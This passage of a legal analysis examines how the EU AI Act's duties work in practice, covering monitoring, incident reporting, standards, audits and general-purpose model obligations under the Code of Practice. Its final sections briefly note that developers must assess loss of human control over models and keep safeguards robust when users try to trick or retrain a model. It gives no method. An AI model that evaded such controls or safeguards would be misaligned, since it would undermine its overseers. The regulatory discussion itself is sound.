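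Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider must use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with Articles 8 to 15, which implies that a system can stop complying even if the provider's original work was good. The hiring company would need its customers to report how many returning women they ranked and interviewed. Some won't want to, and many won't have the figures, so the company should state in its monitoring plan what it will do instead, such as repeating its own test every quarter on recent applications.

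The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The amendment replaced it with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves the hiring company three months to use it. According to the amendment's preamble, companies will have more freedom to design monitoring that suits their organisation, which moves this duty slightly towards the duty-of-care reading.

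A serious incident brings stricter deadlines. Under the definition attached to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, this is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against returning women would be such a breach.

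| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must normally report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

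In a discrimination case, it may be hard to say when the fifteen days for reporting begin. A patient's death or a power station's shutdown is easy to see, but it may take a court to establish that a ranking was unlawful. Waiting for the judgment would defeat the purpose of the rule. If the quarterly test shows a gap of 9 points and three customers have reported complaints, the company would be wise to report.

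The provider should tell the authorities before it repairs the software. It must investigate without delay, but until it has told them, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who finds the fault and immediately overwrites the old model may have helped the applicants but destroyed the best evidence. Keeping an exact copy of the old version solves most of this problem.

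The European Commission was due to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) followed in late September and describes reporting as an early warning system for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

### What the employer must add

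The company's file covers the software as the company expects employers to use it. An employer that interviews far fewer people than expected, or feeds in badly scanned CVs with missing dates, can produce a bias that the company's test would not reveal.

The oversight that Article 26 requires of employers can catch some of this. For the career-break risk, a recruiter could read the applications just below the cut-off, with the freedom to move one up. If nobody has overridden the ranking in a year, the oversight is probably only nominal.

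Where the employer controls the software's input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the software's purpose. As part of its monitoring, it must pass relevant information to the provider. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

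An employer would benefit from keeping a record of who oversaw each ranking and what they changed, even though the Act doesn't require employers to keep a technical file like the provider's. Without that record, the employer will struggle to show that it took the "appropriate" measures that Article 26 requires.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses the hiring software is exempt, while a city council is not. The council would have to cover six points before it first uses the software:

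- how it will use the software, for example to decide whom to interview for office jobs;
- how long and how often, say for one year and about forty vacancies;
- who is likely to be affected, including women returning from career breaks;
- the specific risks to them, drawing on the provider's instructions, such as the lack of reliable figures for very long breaks;
- how staff will oversee the software, perhaps by reading every application with a break of more than five years;
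- what the council will do if the harm occurs, including who handles complaints and whether someone will review past rejections.

The council sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office must develop, and enters a summary in the public database. It may rely on an earlier assessment from a similar case, including one by the provider, but must update it when circumstances change. Under the 2026 amendment, it can refer to or copy relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. This saves some writing, but copying a general passage about privacy would not address career breaks.

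Article 27 requires the council to assess the risk to applicants and plan for it, but sets no limit on that risk. This makes it one of the clearest process duties in the Act.

### Who must prove what

A provider must demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, whereas in a negligence case the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless. Article 21 also requires the provider to hand over all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity, and to give access on request to the logs it controls. The authority needs a reason for its request, but it does not first have to prove that the software is biased.

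If the hiring company has no test report, the authority can find a breach of the documentation rules without deciding whether returning women were worse off. If a report shows a gap of 1 point, the authority will need contrary evidence, such as its own test or figures from employers, before it can reasonably conclude that the software does not comply.

The Act has no explicit rule for cases where the evidence is weak on both sides. The duty to "demonstrate" suggests that doubt counts against the provider when an authority decides whether to order it to correct the software. But EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to large fines for breaking competition law, so the authority must prove the infringement and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. They would probably do the same with large fines under the AI Act, so the same weak evidence could be enough for an order to correct the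 software but not for a fine.

### The Bulgarian tax agency case

The EU's top court has already decided who must prove that "appropriate" measures were in place, but in a case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, according to a case summary by the Ministry of Justice of Georgia. Hundreds of them sued.

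One of them, known as VB, claimed compensation because she feared that someone would misuse her data. Articles 24 and 32 of the GDPR required the agency to protect the data with appropriate technical and organisational measures. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not shown that the agency's security was inadequate. According to the law report by ICLR, a British publisher of case law, the Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court asked on appeal whether the breach alone could prove that the security was inadequate. If not, it asked how closely courts should examine the measures and who had to prove what.

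The Court of Justice answered in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21) on 14 December 2023. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a commentary in a data protection journal, calls it the Court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements. The Court made three main points on proof.

- A successful attack is not enough to show that the security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and does not assume that organisations can eliminate breaches.
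- The organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The person suing does not have to prove the opposite.
- National courts must examine the substance of the measures, including how the organisation carried them out, and weigh them against the actual risks. They can't stop at the fact that it had a security policy.

This is close to the duty-of-care reading with the burden of proof reversed. A careful organisation escapes liability even if serious harm occurs, but only if it can prove it was careful, so one that kept no records could still be held liable.

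The first point applies readily to the AI Act's process duties. One returning woman's unfair rejection does not prove that the company's risk management was poor, just as one successful hack did not prove that the tax agency's security was poor. Article 9 also allows for some remaining risk. The third point should apply too, because an authority cannot properly check the career-break file without asking whether 2,000 applications were a sensible sample.

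The reasoning fits Article 15 less well, because that article is about the system's performance, while the GDPR provision is about measures. A provider can prove that it took good measures even if its software is less accurate than declared. The harm also has a different source, since a criminal attacked the tax agency from outside, while the hiring software produced its ranking by itself. A persistent gap between declared and actual accuracy is therefore better evidence about the product than a hack is about a security system.

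Another difference is that Article 32 of the GDPR expressly lets organisations consider "the costs of implementation" when choosing security measures, while Article 9 of the AI Act has no such wording. A provider that relied on the judgment to defend a cheap safeguard would therefore be relying on an allowance for cost that the AI Act does not clearly give.

On the burden of proof, the Court relied on the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. The AI Act has no general principle of that name, but Articles 11, 16 and 21 have much the same effect when an authority asks for proof. It is not clear that they have this effect when an applicant asks. VB was suing under a GDPR article that gives individuals a right to compensation, and the AI Act has no equivalent. The hiring company should therefore expect to have to prove its compliance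 to a market surveillance authority, but a returning applicant who sues the company cannot assume that the judgment relieves her of the burden of proof.

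## Whether standards and paperwork prove that care was taken

When an authority asks the hiring company to prove its compliance, it will get documents that the company wrote itself. Sceptics of the Act think this undermines both readings. A company could fill in every heading of Annex IV, choose a risk-scoring method that makes its risks look small, sign the declaration and sell software that a careful engineer would not have released. If authorities accept a complete file as proof of a safe system, the Act in practice demands less than reasonable care. A judge in a negligence case has to ask what a reasonable company would have done, but an official with two hundred files to review may only check that each document is there.

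### Who assesses the system

Article 43 determines how far a provider can rely on its own assessment of compliance. The table combines the original text, from the European Commission's *Article 43* page, with the amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, exams, credit, critical infrastructure and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
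| Biometric system, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitutes | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system, if there are no such standards or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| The same, but for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
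| AI in an Annex I product, such as a medical device | Whoever that product's own law requires |

If the maker of a facial recognition system followed the standards, authorities would therefore presume that the system complies, and the maker would no longer need an outside assessor. The maker does need one until the standards are available, so their arrival will reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems.

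A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies its system. Changes that a self-learning system makes after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and described them in its documentation. If the hiring company's software retrains itself every month within limits set out in that documentation, nobody has to assess it again.

Product-safety law relies on manufacturers because they know the design and production process better than any outsider. That is often true of software too. But Kaminski and Selbst report that European scholars and activists object to self-assessment for systems that affect people's rights, and they find it even more surprising for critical infrastructure. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law, but it would have to consider how well self-assessment is working and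 whether there are enough notified bodies.

### A hard shell and a soft interior

Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard on the outside and soft inside. It binds companies directly and carries large fines, but phrases like "sufficiently representative" leave the real requirements for others to write. Most will be written by CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Their standards are voluntary, but Kaminski and Selbst expect them to become the law in practice, because companies want certainty above all. They find it "downright bizarre" to leave decisions about fundamental rights to such bodies. They also expect American and Chinese influence on the standards, since organisations outside Europe wrote AI standards first and world trade rules push Europe to use international ones.

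They acknowledge some safeguards. European standards bodies work under closer public supervision than American ones, and the Commission can reject a standard. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have access to the standards at issue in that case. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the drafting of the AI standards is.

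The sceptics' best evidence comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it in much detail. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, some of which changed how they treated people. She called the rest symbolic compliance.

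*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated the existence of such a policy or office as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. They did so most often when the person suing had little power, and when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe directly. Both conditions would apply to a rejected applicant challenging a decision made by hiring software.

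Ari Waldman made a similar argument about data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies responded to vague privacy laws with policies, training courses and impact assessments, and bought software from vendors who had turned the legal requirements into checklists.

This research shows that officials can gradually come to accept the form of compliance in place of its substance, without anyone acting in bad faith. It does not show how European market surveillance authorities will behave, since they can test a product and an American judge can't. We also can't infer from a judge's deference how much the employer actually discriminated.

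### How a standard becomes a presumption

The presumption of conformity could speed this up. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the amended text in the European Union's *Article 40* describe how it arises.

1. The Commission requests a standard. For high-risk AI it has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts it. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. An annex to the finished standard lists which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.
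3. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. It can exclude parts of the standard.
4. A provider applies the standard. Authorities must then presume that its system meets the legal requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover" them.
5. An authority that disagrees has to disprove conformity. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof.

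An authority could rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence that the system follows the standard but still fails a requirement. It could also show that the presumption does not apply, because the company did not follow the standard or because the standard does not cover the point in dispute. *Presumption of conformity*, a note from KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, warns that even a standard listed in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect.

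Suppose a future standard on bias testing calls for at least 500 applications from each group. The hiring company tests 500, although its engineers know that career breaks vary so much that a reliable test needs 2,000. A careful company would test 2,000, but this one can show that it met the standard, and the authority then has to find out what the engineers knew and explain why 500 was too few.

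Negligence law treats common practice with more suspicion. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any other tug owners supplied radios, but the court said that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. Following a standard is good evidence of care in a negligence case, but the judge can still find that the standard was too low. An authority under the AI Act can reach the same conclusion, but it has to start by presuming that a company that followed the standard complied with the Act. This presumption could turn an open standard of care into a checklist, since a company that has met every clause has little legal reason to ask what else a careful company would do.

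A checklist can still help some companies. For example, a start-up that doesn't know about confidence intervals would probably test its software better with a standard than without one.

### One standard so far

Most of the standards don't exist yet. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's research service. CEN's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late. Its draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out on 7 May, more than eight months late.

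The only finished standard is EN 18286 on quality management, from July 2026. It became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The legal effect of the quality management standard is less clear than CEN-CENELEC's announcement that it "changes everything" suggests. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), but quality management is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. The European Commission's amended request to the standards bodies likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Adam Leon Smith, however, wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft was intended to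 give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for Section 3, but only in a sentence about standards that serve both the AI Act and the Annex I product laws.

On a strict reading, the hiring company could fully follow the one available standard and gain no presumption. An authority would no doubt still treat following the standard as good evidence that the company's quality management was sound. Either way, following it creates no presumption that the software is accurate or fair.

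Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity, if the standards are late or do too little for fundamental rights. The missed deadlines meet one of the conditions, but the Commission must also conclude that no suitable standard will appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

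### What the draft says about acceptable risk

The most important standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft, so the final text may differ. The draft dates from May 2026, and public comments in Germany closed on 11 November, according to the German standards body's page, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate clauses on criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and ranks the ways of controlling risks. It defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A non-binding annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

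The drafters' decision to leave out the numbers is understandable, because they would need one standard for exam scoring, credit scoring and triage, and there may be no existing method for deciding what risks to rights are acceptable. Prinzie's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded standards forum, noted that many such methods exist for health and safety but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. Her example was a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects from a course. She wrote that the system's benefits to others do not usually make up for that, and she asked readers for suggestions. The only reply recommended a technical draft about AI in network management.

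This leaves the sceptics with a strong argument. The hiring company set its limit for returning women at a gap of 2 percentage points, but it could have chosen 8. If it then followed every clause of the standard and its system showed a gap of 7, authorities might have to presume that the remaining risk was acceptable because it met a criterion the company had chosen. The draft standard leaves this choice to the provider, though Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that even standards bodies should make it.

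Under Article 40, the presumption extends only as far as the standard does, and a standard that specifies no acceptable level of risk arguably does not cover whether a given level is acceptable. On this view, the company would be presumed to have chosen its criterion by a proper process, but an authority could still say that 8 points was far too many. This seems the better interpretation, but much will depend on the annex that matches the standard's clauses to legal requirements. If the final version lists the whole of Article 9(5) as covered and the Commission accepts that, the sceptics will have been right.

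### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The AI Act does not require this outside check. Employers in New York must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The career-break figures would give 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 before the company retrained its software and 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95 afterwards. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It also requires ratios only for sex and for race or ethnicity, so an audit could miss the bias against applicants over fifty. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's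 rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

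The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without an audit may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its recruiters make enough of the decisions for the law not to apply. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". This discretion may also explain the good scores, since an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

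The AI Act has a similar weakness, because providers can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class based on their own assessment. Kaminski and Selbst consider this the clearest example of the Act's light touch. But the hiring company could not use this exemption, because systems that profile people don't qualify for it.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that the responsible city department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It adds that the department had received two complaints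 in two years, and that staff correctly directed only three of the twelve test calls the auditors made to the city's complaint line. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that this should lead to stronger and more structured enforcement.

The New York evidence supports the sceptics, although most of these employers published no paperwork at all, and the sceptics fear that companies will produce impressive paperwork in place of care. The 32 reviews support them better, because officials looked at real documents and passed nearly all of them. The AI Act requires much more than New York does, including a risk process, a technical file and a system that meets Article 15, so enforcement would have to fail more badly to make its obligations meaningless.

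### The breast implants that passed inspection

Outside assessors can also accept paperwork as sufficient proof of care. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was its notified body. PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave the staff time to hide the industrial gel. It did not test the implants or look through PIP's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

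Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for 40,000 euros because PIP was insolvent. She argued that TÜV could have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court how much checking a notified body had to do.

The Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) on 16 February 2017 that, under the medical-device directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left national law to determine when a notified body at fault must compensate patients.

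The certifier therefore had an obligation of means. It did not guarantee the implants, and it could rely largely on the manufacturer's documents as long as nothing looked wrong. If courts treat the AI Act's notified bodies the same way, a certificate for a biometric system will show that a reasonably diligent assessor found no cause for alarm, but it will not prove that the system works.

National courts did not agree on whether TÜV had met this standard. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in May 2021 in a case brought by other women. By then the EU had tightened the law with its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to audit a provider's quality management periodically, and the 2026 amendment extends this to AI in Annex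 I products, but the Act does not expressly require unannounced audits. Notified bodies under the Act can run their own tests, though, so they need not rely on documents alone.

### What records are good for

Defenders of documentation can cite the same two cases. If Schmitt was right about the invoices, the evidence against PIP was on file for years and TÜV never asked for it. The Comptroller's staff found their 17 potential problems in the same published audits that the city had already approved. In both cases a competent reviewer could have found the failure from the records, and in New York that happened.

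Kaminski and Selbst, who are critical of the Act's design, write that "the real point of the documentation is enabling later oversight by government bodies". Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. A company that invents a test result therefore has to invent matching data, and one that tested only 90 women with very long career breaks can't later pretend it tested 2,000.

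Records can also change what a company does before anyone inspects it. The hiring company, for example, had to set its threshold before the career-break test. Medical research offers some evidence that committing in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by the American government before and after 2000, when researchers first had to register in advance what they would measure. They found that 17 of the 30 earlier trials reported a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with only 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things changed over those years, but the most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer pick whichever outcome looked best.

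Registration works partly because outsiders can see the date. The hiring company keeps its threshold in its own files, where someone could change it later, so an authority should check the version history as well as the signature. Companies also learn what not to write down. The consultants who told device makers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document understood that records can expose a company.

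Annex IV still requires a careless company to record the reasons for its design choices, and leaving them out is itself a breach. If the company admits that it found a bias, estimated the cost of fixing it and released the software anyway, it supplies the best evidence against itself. If it lies, an authority may discover the lie from its data, its logs or its former employees. None of this helps unless the authority has the staff to examine the file. An official who wants to know whether the software treats returning women fairly should also rerun the test on new applications, as well as read the old report.

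## What developers of general-purpose models must show

If the hiring company built its software on another company's language model, the developer of that model also has duties under the Act. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, so there is already some evidence of how companies respond to them.

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act mostly describe what the developer of a general-purpose model must do. The model itself needs no conformity assessment or CE marking, and it faces no accuracy requirement like the one in Article 15. This part of the Act is therefore the most likely to be a pure duty of care.

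### Effort or result, duty by duty

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk. The table uses the wording that Eduverse reproduces.

| Duty | Key words | Effort or result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, 53(1)(a) | "draw up and keep up-to-date" | Result |
| Information for companies that build on the model, 53(1)(b) | "make available" | Result |
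| Copyright policy, 53(1)(c) | "put in place a policy" | Mostly effort |
| Summary of training content, 53(1)(d) | "sufficiently detailed" | Result |
| Model evaluation, 55(1)(a) | "reflecting the state of the art" | Effort, to a high standard |
| Systemic risks, 55(1)(b) | "assess and mitigate" | Effort |
| Serious incidents, 55(1)(c) | "without undue delay" | Effort to track them, result in reporting them |
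| Security, 55(1)(d) | "ensure an adequate level" | Disputable |

Three of the four duties in Article 53 require the developer to produce a document. A developer that has no technical documentation is in breach even if it built the model with great care. The information for other companies must also enable the hiring company to understand what the model can and can't do, so a developer that left out a known weakness with long CVs could fail to meet that duty.

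The copyright duty in Article 53(1)(c) is different. Suppose a developer programs its web crawler to skip sites whose owners have opted out of AI training, but a bug makes it copy some of them anyway. The developer has probably met the duty, because it had a sound policy and tried to follow it, but it may still have infringed copyright. The Code of Practice makes the same distinction. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "drawing up, keeping up-to-date and implementing" a policy, and the Code's measures do not affect copyright law itself.

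Article 55(1)(b) matters most for the dispute between the two readings. Unlike Article 9, it has no test of acceptable risk and no reference to technical feasibility. Read literally, it allows a developer to comply by assessing a risk properly and doing something sensible about it, even if much of the risk remains. Recital 115, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, supports this reading. It requires the developer to report serious incidents that occur "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". The drafters evidently thought that a developer could make those efforts and still have an incident, although they left open how much effort is enough.

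The Court of Justice would probably not treat the theft of a model as proof that the developer had breached its security duty, even though the duty to "ensure" a level of protection looks more like a duty of result. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the Court refused to infer from a successful hack that security had been inappropriate.

### The summaries that did not appear

The training-content summary is the easiest of these duties for outsiders to check, because it must be public. Using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers describe the public datasets, private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data they used, and how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure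 of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content of the summaries but can act on complaints.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began to apply, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. OpenAI, Google and Mistral published only very brief descriptions of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found nothing close to the detail the template requires.

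Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that did not carry the official title. They graded the five documents on 242 criteria, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1 and giving more weight to the important ones.

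The four smaller developers scored between 82 and 93 per cent for transparency, with the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models at the top. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33 per cent. Microsoft answered a question about the model's training data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. However, Phi-4 dates from 2024, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that old.

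Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were working on understanding the requirements. Under a duty of care, that effort might count in their favour, but it does not satisfy Article 53(1)(d), which requires a published summary. A volunteer project in Poland had managed to produce one.

Compliance has improved since enforcement began. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is publishing training-data summaries to comply. In August 2026, Blankvoort's group at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

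The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page gives a later count of 80 summaries found and 46 missing. It also reports, citing Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating. The 46 figure is preliminary and does not establish 46 breaches.

### The words that set the level of care

The details on systemic risk are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a "minimum standard of practice". The quotations below come from the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

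Three terms in its glossary determine how much a developer must do.

- "Best practice" is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".
- "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, whether the developer gets there by best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

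The second definition is unusually strict. The draft European standard on risk management for high-risk systems defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice. The maker of the hiring software could therefore meet the state of the art by following that practice, while the developer of the model it is built on would have to do more.

The chapter gives developers more freedom in reducing risks than in measuring them. They must use at least state-of-the-art methods for model evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation, but their safeguards need only be "appropriate". A recital narrows this difference, because under it appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

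### Deciding in advance what is acceptable

Take a developer whose new model is good at finding security flaws in software. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The developer needs a framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk. The framework must set out when the developer will run tests, what risk it will accept, which safeguards each level of risk calls for and who is responsible. It must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest risk level that any of the developer's models has reached. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It reviews the framework at least once a year and explains every change in a log.

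The developer can't choose to ignore the obvious risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks through a structured process. For each risk, it works out scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to attack hospitals, then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", so two developers with the same test results could report them very differently.

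Next, the developer must set its own limits by defining tiers for each of the four risks, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Our developer might place a model in its top cyber tier if the model breaks into a simulated bank network in 10 out of 100 attempts. It must then explain how its use of the tiers "ensures" that the risk is acceptable. If it had chosen 40 successful attempts instead of 10, it would need a convincing reason, but the Code does not specify a correct number.

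The developer must also leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what the model can do and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose the developer treats 5 successes as the practical limit and the model achieves 7. The developer must then apply the safeguards it promised for the top tier, perhaps by giving access only to vetted security firms, and assess the risk again, even though the model would have stayed below that tier without the margin.

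Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, using or selling a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If no safeguard reduces the risks enough, the developer must keep the model off the market, however much it has spent.

Deciding not to release a dangerous model is a precaution that a reasonable company would sometimes take, so requiring it does not necessarily impose a duty of result. Measure 4.2 depends on the developer's own determination, so a developer that followed a sound method and judged the risk acceptable on good evidence has probably not broken it, even if the judgment turns out to be wrong. The developer has to reopen its assessment once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification no longer holds. A high-risk system, by contrast, can fail to conform before its provider has any reason to suspect it. On this point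 the Code fits the duty-of-care reading much better than Article 20 does.

### Safeguards and security

Safeguards against misuse must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they should still work when people try to trick the model or retrain it. The chapter's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. The developer chooses among them. A filter that an unskilled person could bypass in a few hours would fail this test, even if the developer had worked hard on it.

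The rules on theft leave less to the developer's judgement than any other part of the chapter, and come closest to setting a fixed minimum. The developer decides which attackers it will protect against, but these must include insiders and a group roughly comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to a million euros. An appendix lists measures such as encryption, background checks and limits on who can reach the model's parameters. A developer that departs from them must achieve the same objectives in another way.

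### The report to the AI Office

The developer must put all of this in a model report and give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the developer supplies an interim report and the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to launch the model.

The report must include:

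- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations.

The second item commits the developer in advance to what would count as a relevant change. Our developer might write that its justification assumes nobody has connected the model to automated hacking tools. If someone publishes such a connection in March, the developer can't easily claim in June that nothing relevant has changed. It must update the report within a reasonable time, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

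The random samples let the AI Office check the developer's summary. If the developer reports 7 successes in 100 attempts, but the samples show the model stopping because of a software error, the test may have understated what the model can do. Officials can ask for more samples.

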